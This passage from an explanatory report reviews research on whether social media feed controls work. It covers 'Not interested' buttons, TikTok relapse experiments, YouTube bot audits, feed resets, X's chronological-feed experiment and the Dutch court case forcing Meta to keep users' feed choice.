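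Castleman and Korolova suspect that the "See less" control no longer fits the way Facebook selects ads. It stops advertisers from targeting people by their interest in a topic. But with Meta's newer Advantage+ tools, advertisers don't have to choose an interest, because Meta's software chooses an audience based on people's past behaviour. When participants checked why they were seeing a related ad, Facebook usually listed only general criteria such as age and country. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since Facebook doesn't disclose which ads use these tools. The result may not apply to ordinary posts, because advertisers pay to reach people.

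### Few people know about the most useful buttons

Even an effective button helps only the people who know about it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and weighted the answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's adult audience there. About 44 percent didn't know that "Not interested" existed. In the table, the usage figures cover only people who knew about a control and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come from those among them who had tried it.

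| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Average rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

People rated the channel button highest, although it was the control that fewest knew about. They rated deleting from the history second, which matches the order in Mozilla's experiment. This ranking makes sense if most people click as rarely as Mozilla's volunteers did. It is also easier to notice that a channel has disappeared than that a topic has become less common.

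The buttons also take effort to use. Rejecting a recommendation on YouTube took at least two clicks at the time, while Mozilla's button took one. People with Mozilla's button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, including through YouTube's own controls, compared with about 37 times for people without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant because a few people gave a very large amount of feedback. When Mozilla included only people who had given feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. Excluding people based on how much feedback they gave weakens the comparison somewhat, but both versions suggest that an easier button roughly doubles the feedback people give. Mozilla found no sign that the button made people watch fewer videos, an effect that might have given YouTube a reason not to offer one.

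However, only about a third of the people who had the one-click button ever pressed it. Five of the six groups had the button, which is about 19,000 people if the groups were equal in size, and all of them had volunteered for a study of unwanted recommendations. An ordinary user with a less convenient button is unlikely to reject a topic 40 times.

Teenagers face a confusing range of feed controls. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026) describes a review by Cameron Moy, a doctoral student there, of the five platforms most popular with teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. Moy identified nine common types of control, but their availability varies widely by platform. He also warns that little is known about how the platforms label content or how the controls change feeds. His count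 doesn't show how many teenagers use the controls, and Liu and colleagues surveyed only adults.

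## Does the reduction last once a person stops giving feedback?

On TikTok, the reduction often disappears if the person starts watching the topic again. It may last longer if they stop clicking "Not interested" but keep scrolling past those videos, though there is much less evidence for this. The person in the opening case may have stopped using the button and then watched a political video or two to the end.

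### Copying an account to see what a rejection does

Kaplan and colleagues ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones and studied three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. A new account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. On-topic videos made up 89 of the 200 for both cooking and betting, and 76 for fitness. Accounts that skipped everything got 17 cooking videos and three on each of the other two topics.

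The researchers then copied the trained accounts. They recorded the data the app had sent to TikTok about each For You video, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. To check the method, they requested the next 200 videos for an original account and four copies without reporting any of them as watched or skipped, because even skipping would have changed the feeds. All five feeds contained similar amounts of cooking videos, far more than the feeds of untrained accounts.

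In a first test, six copies of a cooking account each went through another 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for the two accounts that kept watching them and 16 percent for the two that skipped them. For the two that marked them "Not interested", the share fell to 4.75 percent, which wasn't significantly different from an untrained account's. These last two had watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so in this test the click affected the feed more than the viewing did.

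### What happened when the accounts started watching again

The main experiment had 15 runs, five for each topic. In each run, two copies of a trained account skipped every video on the topic and two marked every one "Not interested", again for 200 videos. For the next 200 videos, one account from each pair resumed watching the topic while its twin kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse, the return of a rejected topic, if the account that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic than its twin.

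| Topic | Runs in which "Not interested" reduced the topic more than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In total, accounts relapsed in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after clicking. Clicking seems to have protected accounts more, although 15 runs are too few to say how much more. Watching again could still override even a long series of explicit rejections.

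In each of these relapses, the account had started watching the topic again, so the experiment doesn't show that a topic returns unprompted. To test that, the researchers would have needed another copy that stopped clicking "Not interested" but kept skipping the topic. If the topic had come back for that copy and not for its twin, the old clicks would have lost their effect without any new sign of interest.

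According to the paper's abstract, many accounts' feeds were again "dominated" by the topic. The relapse counts don't show that much, because they compare each account with its twin, not with its own feed before the rejections. The test is also strict, requiring 99 percent confidence. If one account saw 10 topic videos out of 200, its twin would have to see about 25 to count as a relapse. A rise from 10 to 20 would not count, though a user would probably notice it.

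It isn't clear why sports betting relapsed least, but possibly it was because an account can only start watching a topic again if the feed still contains some of it. An untrained account gets about one cooking video in every 12, but only one betting video in 67. However, fitness was just as rare in the untrained feeds, and it relapsed in four of the five runs after skipping. TikTok also restricts some gambling content, which may have limited the relapse. Kaplan and colleagues limited the rejection phase to 200 videos partly because longer rejection might have left no videos on the topic to watch in the last phase. A person who rejects a topic for longer might therefore be less likely to see it return than these accounts were.

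The experiment was also short. At roughly 340 videos an hour, the pace implied by the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's estimate of TikTok use, a person who skips half of what they see gets through 200 videos in about 35 minutes. The runs therefore show what happens when someone changes their mind soon after rejecting a topic, but not a month later.

The scripts were also more consistent than people are. In the last phase, they watched every video on the topic. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which real users left most videos unfinished. The scripts also took up no new interest while rejecting the old one, whereas a person who discovers gardening videos, for example, gives the recommender something else to show. Kaplan and colleagues give no dates for their runs and caution that TikTok may change how much weight it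 gives to negative feedback.

The researchers didn't test politics either. In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, TikTok feeds kept showing politics as long as accounts engaged with it, so it could plausibly return when someone starts watching it again. That is a guess from a different experiment, and relapse rates vary by topic, as they did between cooking and betting.

### How much one political video matters

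Records from real TikTok users offer some evidence about politics. *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) presents a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 people in the United States. For each video on a topic, the Post counted how many of the 50 videos before it and the 50 after it were on the same topic. It then averaged the change in that count separately for videos people skipped and videos they watched at least 90 percent of.

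On average, it took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one political video. The figure was the same for cat videos, but 2.2 for videos about mental health. Suppose these effects add up, and someone watches a third of the videos they get on a topic and skips the rest. They skip two videos for every one they watch. That is more than 1.3, so political videos would become rarer, but less than 2.2, so mental health videos would become more common.

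By this measure, watching one or two political videos to the end shouldn't bring the topic back for good if the person skips the next few. A lasting return would take repeated watching, as in the TikTok experiment. But people can easily underestimate how often they watch, because they are likely to remember the political videos they rejected on purpose better than the ones they watched without thinking.

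The Post's figures are correlations. A person who finishes a political video may be following the news, and may also search for politics or like other political posts. Any of these could increase the number of political videos in the next 50. The analysis covers skips, not "Not interested" clicks, and tracks the feed for only a short time afterward. A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how the recommender works.

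Mozilla's YouTube experiment is still the best source of evidence on whether a rejection wears off with time alone. It found no significant change in the effect of feedback over the following weeks, but its volunteers could watch whatever they liked, so the result doesn't isolate the passing of time.

### How quickly YouTube drops an old interest

The opposite case is a person who stops watching a topic without rejecting it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) studies how long YouTube's recommender keeps responding to the old interest. It is the preprint of the 2024 bot study that featured in the dispute over YouTube and extremism.

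The researchers took viewing histories from a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans and had automated accounts watch the same videos in the same order. To test the effect of old interests, they chose 44 people who watched a lot of far-right channels. Each account copied one of these people, some for 30 videos and others for 120. Then all the accounts switched to the history of a person who watched mostly moderate and mainstream channels. "Far-right" describes a channel's score on a partisanship scale, and the researchers didn't grade how extreme each video was.

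Recommendations in the sidebar beside the playing video looked the same as a moderate viewer's within about 30 moderate videos, whether the account had copied the far-right history for 30 videos or for 120. The homepage changed more slowly. For accounts that had watched 30 far-right videos, its average partisanship also became neutral within about 30 moderate videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90. For accounts that had watched 120 far-right videos, the average fell more gradually and was still higher after 90 moderate videos than for the accounts with short histories.

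The sidebar result may be weak evidence of how much past viewing still affects recommendations. Liu and colleagues found that the sidebar depends heavily on the video that is playing, and after the switch that video was usually moderate. The homepage is better evidence, and it suggests that after years of political viewing, the topic would fade slowly and not disappear completely. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested only 120 videos, so the effect of a much longer history is unknown.

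It is also unclear how many days of normal viewing these numbers represent. At five videos a day, 30 videos would take six days and 90 would take 18. But the researchers compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and they acknowledge that the recommender might respond differently at normal speed. They ran the test on desktop computers in early 2023, so it doesn't cover phones or YouTube's current system.

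The accounts brought about this change by watching something else, without clicking "Not interested." None of them went back to the far-right channels afterwards, so the study can't show whether the old interest would have returned faster than a new one would have formed.

### Starting again with a full reset

A reset clears much of what the recommender has inferred about a person, so they don't have to reject videos one at a time. How much it clears depends on the platform. Meta announced Instagram's reset in *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024), and *Reset your algorithm*, an Irish internet safety guide from Webwise, compares it with resets on other platforms. Dave's Computer Tips quotes the text TikTok displays before a refresh.

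| Platform | What the reset changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | The For You feed, which starts again with popular videos | Followed accounts, the Following feed, existing settings such as keyword filters, the profile and inbox |
| Instagram | Suggested posts in Explore, Reels and the main feed | Followed accounts and ads |
| Snapchat | Most of the signals used to personalise public content | Some signals, including demographic ones |
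| YouTube (deleting the watch and search history) | Recommendations that depend on past viewing and searches | Likes, which also affect recommendations |

For someone who wants less politics, the biggest gap in Instagram's reset is that it leaves followed accounts in place. If they follow ten political commentators, those commentators' posts can still appear in the main feed, and liking or sharing them will help personalise the new suggestions. Meta lets people review the accounts they follow as part of the reset, and skipping that step could undo much of the benefit.

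A reset may also erase useful feedback. TechPP (2025), a consumer technology site, reports that Instagram's reset clears earlier "Not interested" marks, so rejected content can appear again. Meta's announcement doesn't mention this. If this is correct, a person who has spent months rejecting political posts loses those rejections along with their viewing history. TikTok's keyword filters survive a refresh, so they are a safer way to keep a topic out of the feed during the first few days.

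A refreshed TikTok feed may still contain politics, because it starts with popular videos, and during an election campaign some of those are likely to be political. It can also become personalised again very quickly. After only 25 search results had been watched on Kaplan and colleagues' new accounts, 38 to 45 percent of the first 200 videos in those accounts' feeds were about one topic. Real users would rarely train a feed so deliberately, but someone who refreshes TikTok and then watches every political video that appears could soon have as political a feed as before.

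Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of a TikTok or Instagram feed after a reset. The closest evidence is a remark in the methods section of the YouTube bot study. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reused more than 150 accounts, clearing each one's watch history between experiments, and report that the first recommendations afterwards showed no sign of the topics the account had watched before. This is encouraging, but they give no figures, and the accounts had mostly just watched videos. If a person has also subscribed to channels and liked hundreds of videos, clearing their watch history leaves more data behind.

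The missing test would be fairly simple with the cloning method. Researchers could make two copies of an account with a long political history, refresh one, and compare the next 200 videos recommended to each copy and to a new account. If the refreshed copy still got more politics than the new account, the refresh would be incomplete. Researchers could then play the same few political videos on the refreshed copy and the new account, and check whether political recommendations increased faster on the refreshed copy.

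NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* describes an audit of Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in which researchers found 51 of 86 child-safety features broken, hard to find or missing. A platform's description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that it works, though the audit doesn't show that resets fail.

### Is it wrong for a feed to relearn so quickly?

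Kaplan and colleagues use "relapse" for a return to an interest that someone had tried to curb. The word suggests that something has gone wrong, which makes sense for sports betting. A person who is trying to stop gambling may reject betting videos when they are thinking clearly and then watch one late at night. A feed that responds by showing more of them puts a moment's weakness ahead of a considered decision. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the decision to reject the videos comes from system 2 and the impulse to watch one comes from system 1.

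Some people in The Philadelphia Inquirer's article describe a similar conflict. Kailey Stephen-Lane temporarily stopped using TikTok because videos about obsessive-compulsive disorder were making her own symptoms worse, and clicking "Not interested" no longer seemed to help. Her account doesn't show whether anxiety still led her to watch some of them to the end.

The same behaviour looks harmless for cooking. Someone who rejects recipes while on a diet and watches them again afterwards has probably changed their mind, and it would be annoying if the feed kept hiding recipes for a year because of the old clicks. Quick relearning also helps people move away from a topic. The YouTube accounts that switched to moderate channels benefited because the recommender weighted recent viewing heavily.

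A platform could instead let old viewing fade quickly and make rejections last longer, as Twitter did in 2023 with its 140-day penalty on rejected authors. It could also require stronger evidence before restoring a rejected topic, such as a search or a like rather than a single finished video. Wrongly restoring a topic can do more harm than wrongly withholding one. A person can search for cooking videos that the feed holds back, but if it brings back betting videos, they have to reject them all over again and may come to harm in the meantime.

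This argument is strongest for "Not interested" clicks, which people make deliberately. A skip is a much vaguer sign, so it makes sense for later watching to override it. The experiment found fewer relapses after clicks than after skips, which fits this distinction. Whether five relapses in 15 runs is still too many depends on what the user wanted, and scripted accounts have no preferences. Researchers would have to ask real people, when a rejected topic returned, whether they were glad to see it.

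Laura Edelson, who worked with the Post on related research, suggests that a topic may persist in a feed because users want it only some of the time. A person might follow politics closely on election night and be sick of it by the weekend. For that person, a permanent block would be too strong and a single click might be too weak. A setting that expires after a few days, which some platforms now offer, could work better.

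## Does switching to a chronological feed undo the algorithm's effects?

In the main experiment on X, people who switched from the ranked feed to a chronological one saw different posts, but their political views hardly changed. This may be because the ranked feed had already influenced which accounts they followed.

### What happened when X users switched feeds

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov. About 76 percent said they normally used the ranked "For You" feed, which was the default, and 24 percent said they used the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to use it until a second survey about seven weeks later.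 Both surveys were completed by 4,965 people.

| Usual feed | Assigned to the chronological feed | Assigned to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 626 (no change) | 580 (ranking switched on) |
| Ranked | 1,841 (ranking switched off) | 1,918 (no change) |

Gauthier and colleagues compared each group that switched feeds with the group that usually used the same original feed and stayed on it. About 85 percent of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

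Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, whichever one they were using. A language model then labelled each post's political leaning and the type of account that wrote it.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
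| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Switching to the chronological feed may only slightly reduce how much politics a person sees. In the new experiment, nearly half of the posts in that feed were still political, only about four percentage points fewer than in the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had also found that ranking barely changed the amount of politics on Twitter. But about 70 percent of the new experiment's participants used X for hard news, so someone who mostly follows friends and musicians might see a bigger drop.

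The sources of posts changed much more than the amount of politics. News outlets took up more than twice as much of the chronological feed as of the ranked one, while activists took up less. The mix of political posts was also slightly more conservative in the ranked feed. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3 percent of the political posts in the ranked feed and 5.4 percent in the chronological one. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 54.2 and 52.4 percent.

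The next table shows how each switch affected people's survey answers, in standard deviations. For political attitudes, a positive number means a shift toward conservative views. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
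| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current events combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small for any one person. If the answers follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. About 25 percent of the people who switched the ranking on considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The change seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, but Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

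Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. The experiment could easily have missed a very small effect, but probably not a full reversal of the effect of switching it on. A full reversal would be −0.12, while the 95 percent confidence interval for the combined questions, calculated from the published P value, runs from about −0.03 to 0.06.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference between the two switches. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the two estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, almost three times the standard error of the sum.

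Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes may be too rigid to change in a few weeks. But another team shifted affective polarisation by reordering the posts in X's ranked feed, so they aren't completely fixed.

### How followed accounts could make the effect last

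If someone follows an account they discovered in the ranked feed, its posts will still appear after they switch to the chronological feed.

A few new accounts can make a large difference because a chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post often. Suppose a person follows 95 accounts that each post twice a day. The ranked feed then introduces them to five political activists who each post 20 times a day, and they follow all five. Back in the chronological feed, the share of posts by these activists is

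(5 × 20) / (5 × 20 + 95 × 2) = 100/290

or about 34 percent, although the activists are only 5 percent of the followed accounts. Turning off the ranking would do nothing about these posts. The person would have to unfollow or mute the activists.

The researchers collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants. People who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations), especially conservative political activists (by 0.18). The number of liberal accounts and news outlets they followed didn't change significantly. People who switched the ranking off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they seem to have kept most of the accounts they already had.

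Gauthier and colleagues also used the browser data to examine what people would see if they returned to the chronological feed. Among people who had started on that feed, they compared those who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed with those who had stayed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the first group's chronological feeds, a relative increase of 60 percent, which implies a rise from about 15 to 24 percent. The groups did not differ in this way before the experiment, so the difference most likely came from accounts that people followed during it.

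The confidence interval for this result is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points. Even at the low end, people who turned the ranking off again would return to a different chronological feed from the one they had left.

### What the experiment doesn't show

No participant switched the ranking on and then off again. The people who followed new conservative accounts were still on the ranked feed when the experiment ended. Those who switched the ranking off were a different group, who had already been using it for an unknown length of time. The claim in the paper's abstract that users continue to follow the conservative activists after switching off the algorithm is therefore a reasonable inference from two groups rather than an observation of the same people.

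A longer experiment could directly test whether the accounts people follow while using the ranked feed keep its effect going after they switch back. Researchers could keep users on the ranked feed for seven weeks, then return a random half to the chronological feed and survey everyone again seven weeks later. They could ask some of those who switched back to unfollow the accounts they had added. If those accounts keep the effect going, the views of people who unfollowed them should move back more than the views of people who only changed the setting.

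People's opinions may also last without further exposure. Someone who has changed their mind about the war in Ukraine may keep the new opinion even after unfollowing every account that influenced them. The experiment can't separate this lasting persuasion from the effect of continuing to see the same accounts.

Another problem is that the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results. But they acknowledge that the groups may also differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, which could contribute to the asymmetry. Someone who normally avoids the algorithmic feed may react to it more strongly than someone who has used it for years.

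The ranked feed was X's default, so many of these people had probably used it before they switched away. The paper's phrase "initial exposure" can therefore be misleading, because the experiment measured a new period of exposure in people who already had accounts. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), similarly says the study gives no information on how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

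The evidence on followed accounts is based on fewer people than the headline number. Of the 2,387 participants who shared their lists of followed accounts, only 556 had started on the chronological feed. Only 599 participants ran the browser extension at the end, so if about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, the 9.0-point result is based on roughly 150 people.

The results cover one platform in the United States in 2023, about a year before Musk endorsed Trump and well before X introduced the ranking code it released in 2026. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the ranking promoted whatever drew engagement, and that content happened to be more conservative at the time. If he is right, the same process could push people the other way in a different country or year, much as the tilt differed between the two TikTok audits.

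### The earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X study, the main evidence on chronological feeds came from Guess and colleagues' 2023 paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They worked with Meta during the 2020 US election and randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and their feeds changed substantially, but the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

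On Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed contained more political content than the ranked one, whereas on X it contained slightly less. Whether turning off the ranking reduces political content depends on which accounts a person follows and how much the platform's ranking was suppressing such content.

The Meta result could mean that the ranking never had a political effect, or that it had one that lasted after people switched it off. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one. Many people still took the result as evidence that the algorithm doesn't influence political views, according to *Social Networks*, a T-invariant article about Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, who co-wrote the X study.

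The X experiment shows that the second explanation is possible, because switching the ranking on had an effect and switching it off had none. The same may not have happened on Facebook, where feeds in 2020 contained more posts from friends and family and Meta's ranking had different aims. Quattrociocchi considers the two studies complementary and attributes their different results to differences between the platforms.

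Critics of the Meta study have also objected to the company's role. Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, considered the research rigorous but called his commentary *Independence by permission* because the academics depended on Meta for access and for information about what data it had. Bagchi and colleagues argued in a letter to *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election in ways that reduced misinformation. If so, the study compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual, and the usual ranked feed might have had a larger effect.

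The random assignment still makes the study a fair comparison of the feeds that Meta was running at the time. Gauthier and colleagues found the same lack of effect from switching off the ranking on X, without that company's help, which makes it less likely that Meta's involvement produced the main result. The objection about temporary changes is harder to dismiss, and it applies to some extent to any experiment on a live platform. X could also have changed its ranking during the seven-week experiment without the researchers knowing.

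In other experiments, people stopped using a platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving during the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the effect didn't meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, while people who switch to a chronological feed still see them. The results therefore fit the idea that followed accounts make the algorithm's effects last. But people who leave also have more time for other things, so the experiments don't isolate the influence of those accounts.

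### If everyone switched at once

These experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept the old ones. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulates what could happen if a whole network switched. Its model, fitted to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022, first estimates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, and then which of those the user retweets.

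When every simulated user had a chronological feed, they spread their retweets over more politicians and outlets, and the audiences of these accounts overlapped more. This happened in every simulated month, and retweeting fell only modestly. An experiment on individuals could miss this effect, because how audiences divide into groups depends on the whole network. The Meta result therefore doesn't rule out benefits from changing everyone's feed.

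However, the simulation leaves out several ways people might respond. Simulated politicians and outlets post exactly what they posted in reality, although a chronological feed would reward them for posting more often. Users also never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, so the model can't represent people discovering new accounts, which is how Gauthier and colleagues think the ranking has its lasting effect. The model reproduced the real monthly changes in how audiences divide only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61. The simulation is a reason to test a chronological feed on a whole community, but it isn't evidence that one would work.

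### When the setting itself doesn't last

A chronological feed can only help while the setting stays on. Facebook and Instagram used to return users to a personalised feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section, according to a document published by the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen, so users had to select the chronological feed again each time.

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, which is using data about a person to predict what they want (Article 38). Platforms that offer several versions must let people select and change their preferred one directly and easily (Article 27). The act also prohibits "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate people or interfere with their choices (Article 25).

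Article 38 does not specifically require a chronological feed. A platform could also comply by showing everyone in a country the same popular posts.

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the setting after Meta refused its demands and talks failed, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Facebook and Instagram violated Articles 27 and 38. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, explains that the court did not accept that moving between sections of an app was a deliberate choice to return to the personalised feed. The court also found that making people choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue", contrary to Article 25.

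The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice of feed when they move between sections or close and reopen the app. Meta also had to make the option easier to find in several places, including Facebook's home page and both platforms' short-video sections. It faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

Bits of Freedom had asked for a quick ruling because the Netherlands had a parliamentary election on 29 October. But an appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, ten weeks after the vote. Technical problems were expected to delay the changes until mid-March for about 4 percent of users.

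In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of non-compliance, compared with 50 days for the old one. The group also argued that a small arrow next to Instagram's "For You" label did not offer the choice clearly enough, but the court disagreed because such arrows commonly open a menu.

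The appeal ruling doesn't settle whether Meta broke the law. Meta withdrew its main objections shortly before the hearing, so the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt mostly with the urgency of the case and the penalty. The company still disputes the violation and told the court it would contest it in full proceedings. CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* quotes a spokesperson saying the company is confident it complies with the Digital Services Act.

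Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri reports that Bits of Freedom announced the appeal on 21 May, and he was still awaiting a ruling when he wrote in July. The court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, without reassessing the facts. A ruling for Meta might let it give Dutch users the same design as other Europeans again, while a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how courts elsewhere in the EU interpret the law.

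In the meantime, the orders still apply. Bits of Freedom (2026) says that most Dutch users have been able to choose a chronological feed of followed accounts since the start of the year. In August, the group reported in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) that it had spent months using the apps to check whether Meta was following the orders.

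A lasting setting may still have drawbacks. Fabbri lists a complaint by Bits of Freedom that the version without profiling lacked some of the platforms' essential functions. The appeal judges didn't examine this complaint because the group hadn't attached a formal demand to it. If people lose useful features when they choose a chronological feed, many may switch back themselves, even though the platform no longer switches them back automatically.

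### Would people choose a chronological feed?

In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 percent of Americans say they prefer chronological feeds and 26 percent say they prefer ranked ones. But among the heaviest users, 44 percent prefer ranked feeds and 38 percent prefer chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) reports that the preference is strongly linked to age.

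Frequent users may adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it, as Sky TG24 suggests, or people who already like ranked feeds may spend more time on social media. The X experiment shows that ranking can increase use. About 82 percent of the people who switched to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The experiment doesn't show whether the people who switched also came to prefer the ranked feed.

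People may also choose differently in practice than they say they would in a survey. In the X study, only 24 percent of participants were using the chronological feed at the start, although it was available to everyone. That figure comes from one platform three years before news of the survey appeared, so it isn't directly comparable with the survey result. Still, many people who would prefer a chronological feed probably never change the default. Others may try one and find it dull, like the three Xiaohongshu users who turned personalisation off and then on again.

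According to Fabbri, the European Commission invited bids in August 2025 for research on, among other things, how often people use controls such as switching to a recommender that doesn't use profiling.

Some governments want to change the default so that people who never open the settings also get a chronological feed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes an Australian government plan to do this and suggests other countries may treat it as a trial. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Australia's parliament passed online safety laws with an algorithm feature. The group that campaigned for the change now wants the United Kingdom to let users opt in to recommendations.

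If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, a chronological default would probably affect new users most, because they would choose whom to follow before a ranked feed had suggested anyone. Existing users would still follow any accounts they had found through the ranked feed, unless they unfollowed them.

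## Does a feed get better or worse with time?

Records donated by TikTok users show that they watched and liked more over several months but finished about the same share of videos. A feed can therefore look better by one measure and worse by another. We know least about satisfaction, because none of the studies asked the same people repeatedly whether they were satisfied with their feeds.

### What counts as a better feed

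*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) came out of the workshop with experts from seven platforms that Milli and colleagues describe. It separates engagement from retention, which is whether people choose to keep using a platform. Platforms also score posts for quality, for instance for clickbait, and these scores don't depend on who sees the post. Surveys measure satisfaction with a single post or with the whole platform.

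None of these measures shows whether people later regret how they spent their time. A person can enjoy most of the videos in a session and still wish they had spent the evening differently. Another useful measure is the share of posts a person would rather not have seen.

The table shows how these measures could disagree for one invented user.

| Measure | First week | Fourth month |
|---|---|---|
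| Time per day | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Videos per day | 100 | 200 |
| Videos liked | 6% | 9% |
| Videos finished | 45% | 45% |
| Videos the person was glad to see | 60% | 45% |
| Unwanted videos | 10% | 20% |
| Satisfaction with the feed, from 1 to 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Evenings regretted per week | 1 | 4 |

A platform that tracked only time spent and likes would conclude that the feed had improved and miss the fall in satisfaction. The person does see more videos they are glad to see, 90 a day compared with 60. But of the 100 extra videos, they welcome only 30 and actively dislike another 30.

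### What rose and what stayed flat on TikTok

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) studied the TikTok viewing histories of 347 people, covering 9.2 million video views between July 2020 and February 2022. The histories show when each video started but not how long the person watched, so the researchers estimated viewing time from the gap before the next video. They then lined up the histories by each person's first recorded day.

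| Measure | First day | After 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched per day | 107 | More than 200 |
| Time per day | 29 minutes | More than 50 minutes |
| Videos finished | About 45% | About 45% |
| Likes on videos from accounts not followed | 6% | 12% |
| Likes on videos from followed accounts | 12% | 18% |
| Accounts followed | 40 | 350 |
| Views that came from followed accounts | About 10% | About 10% |

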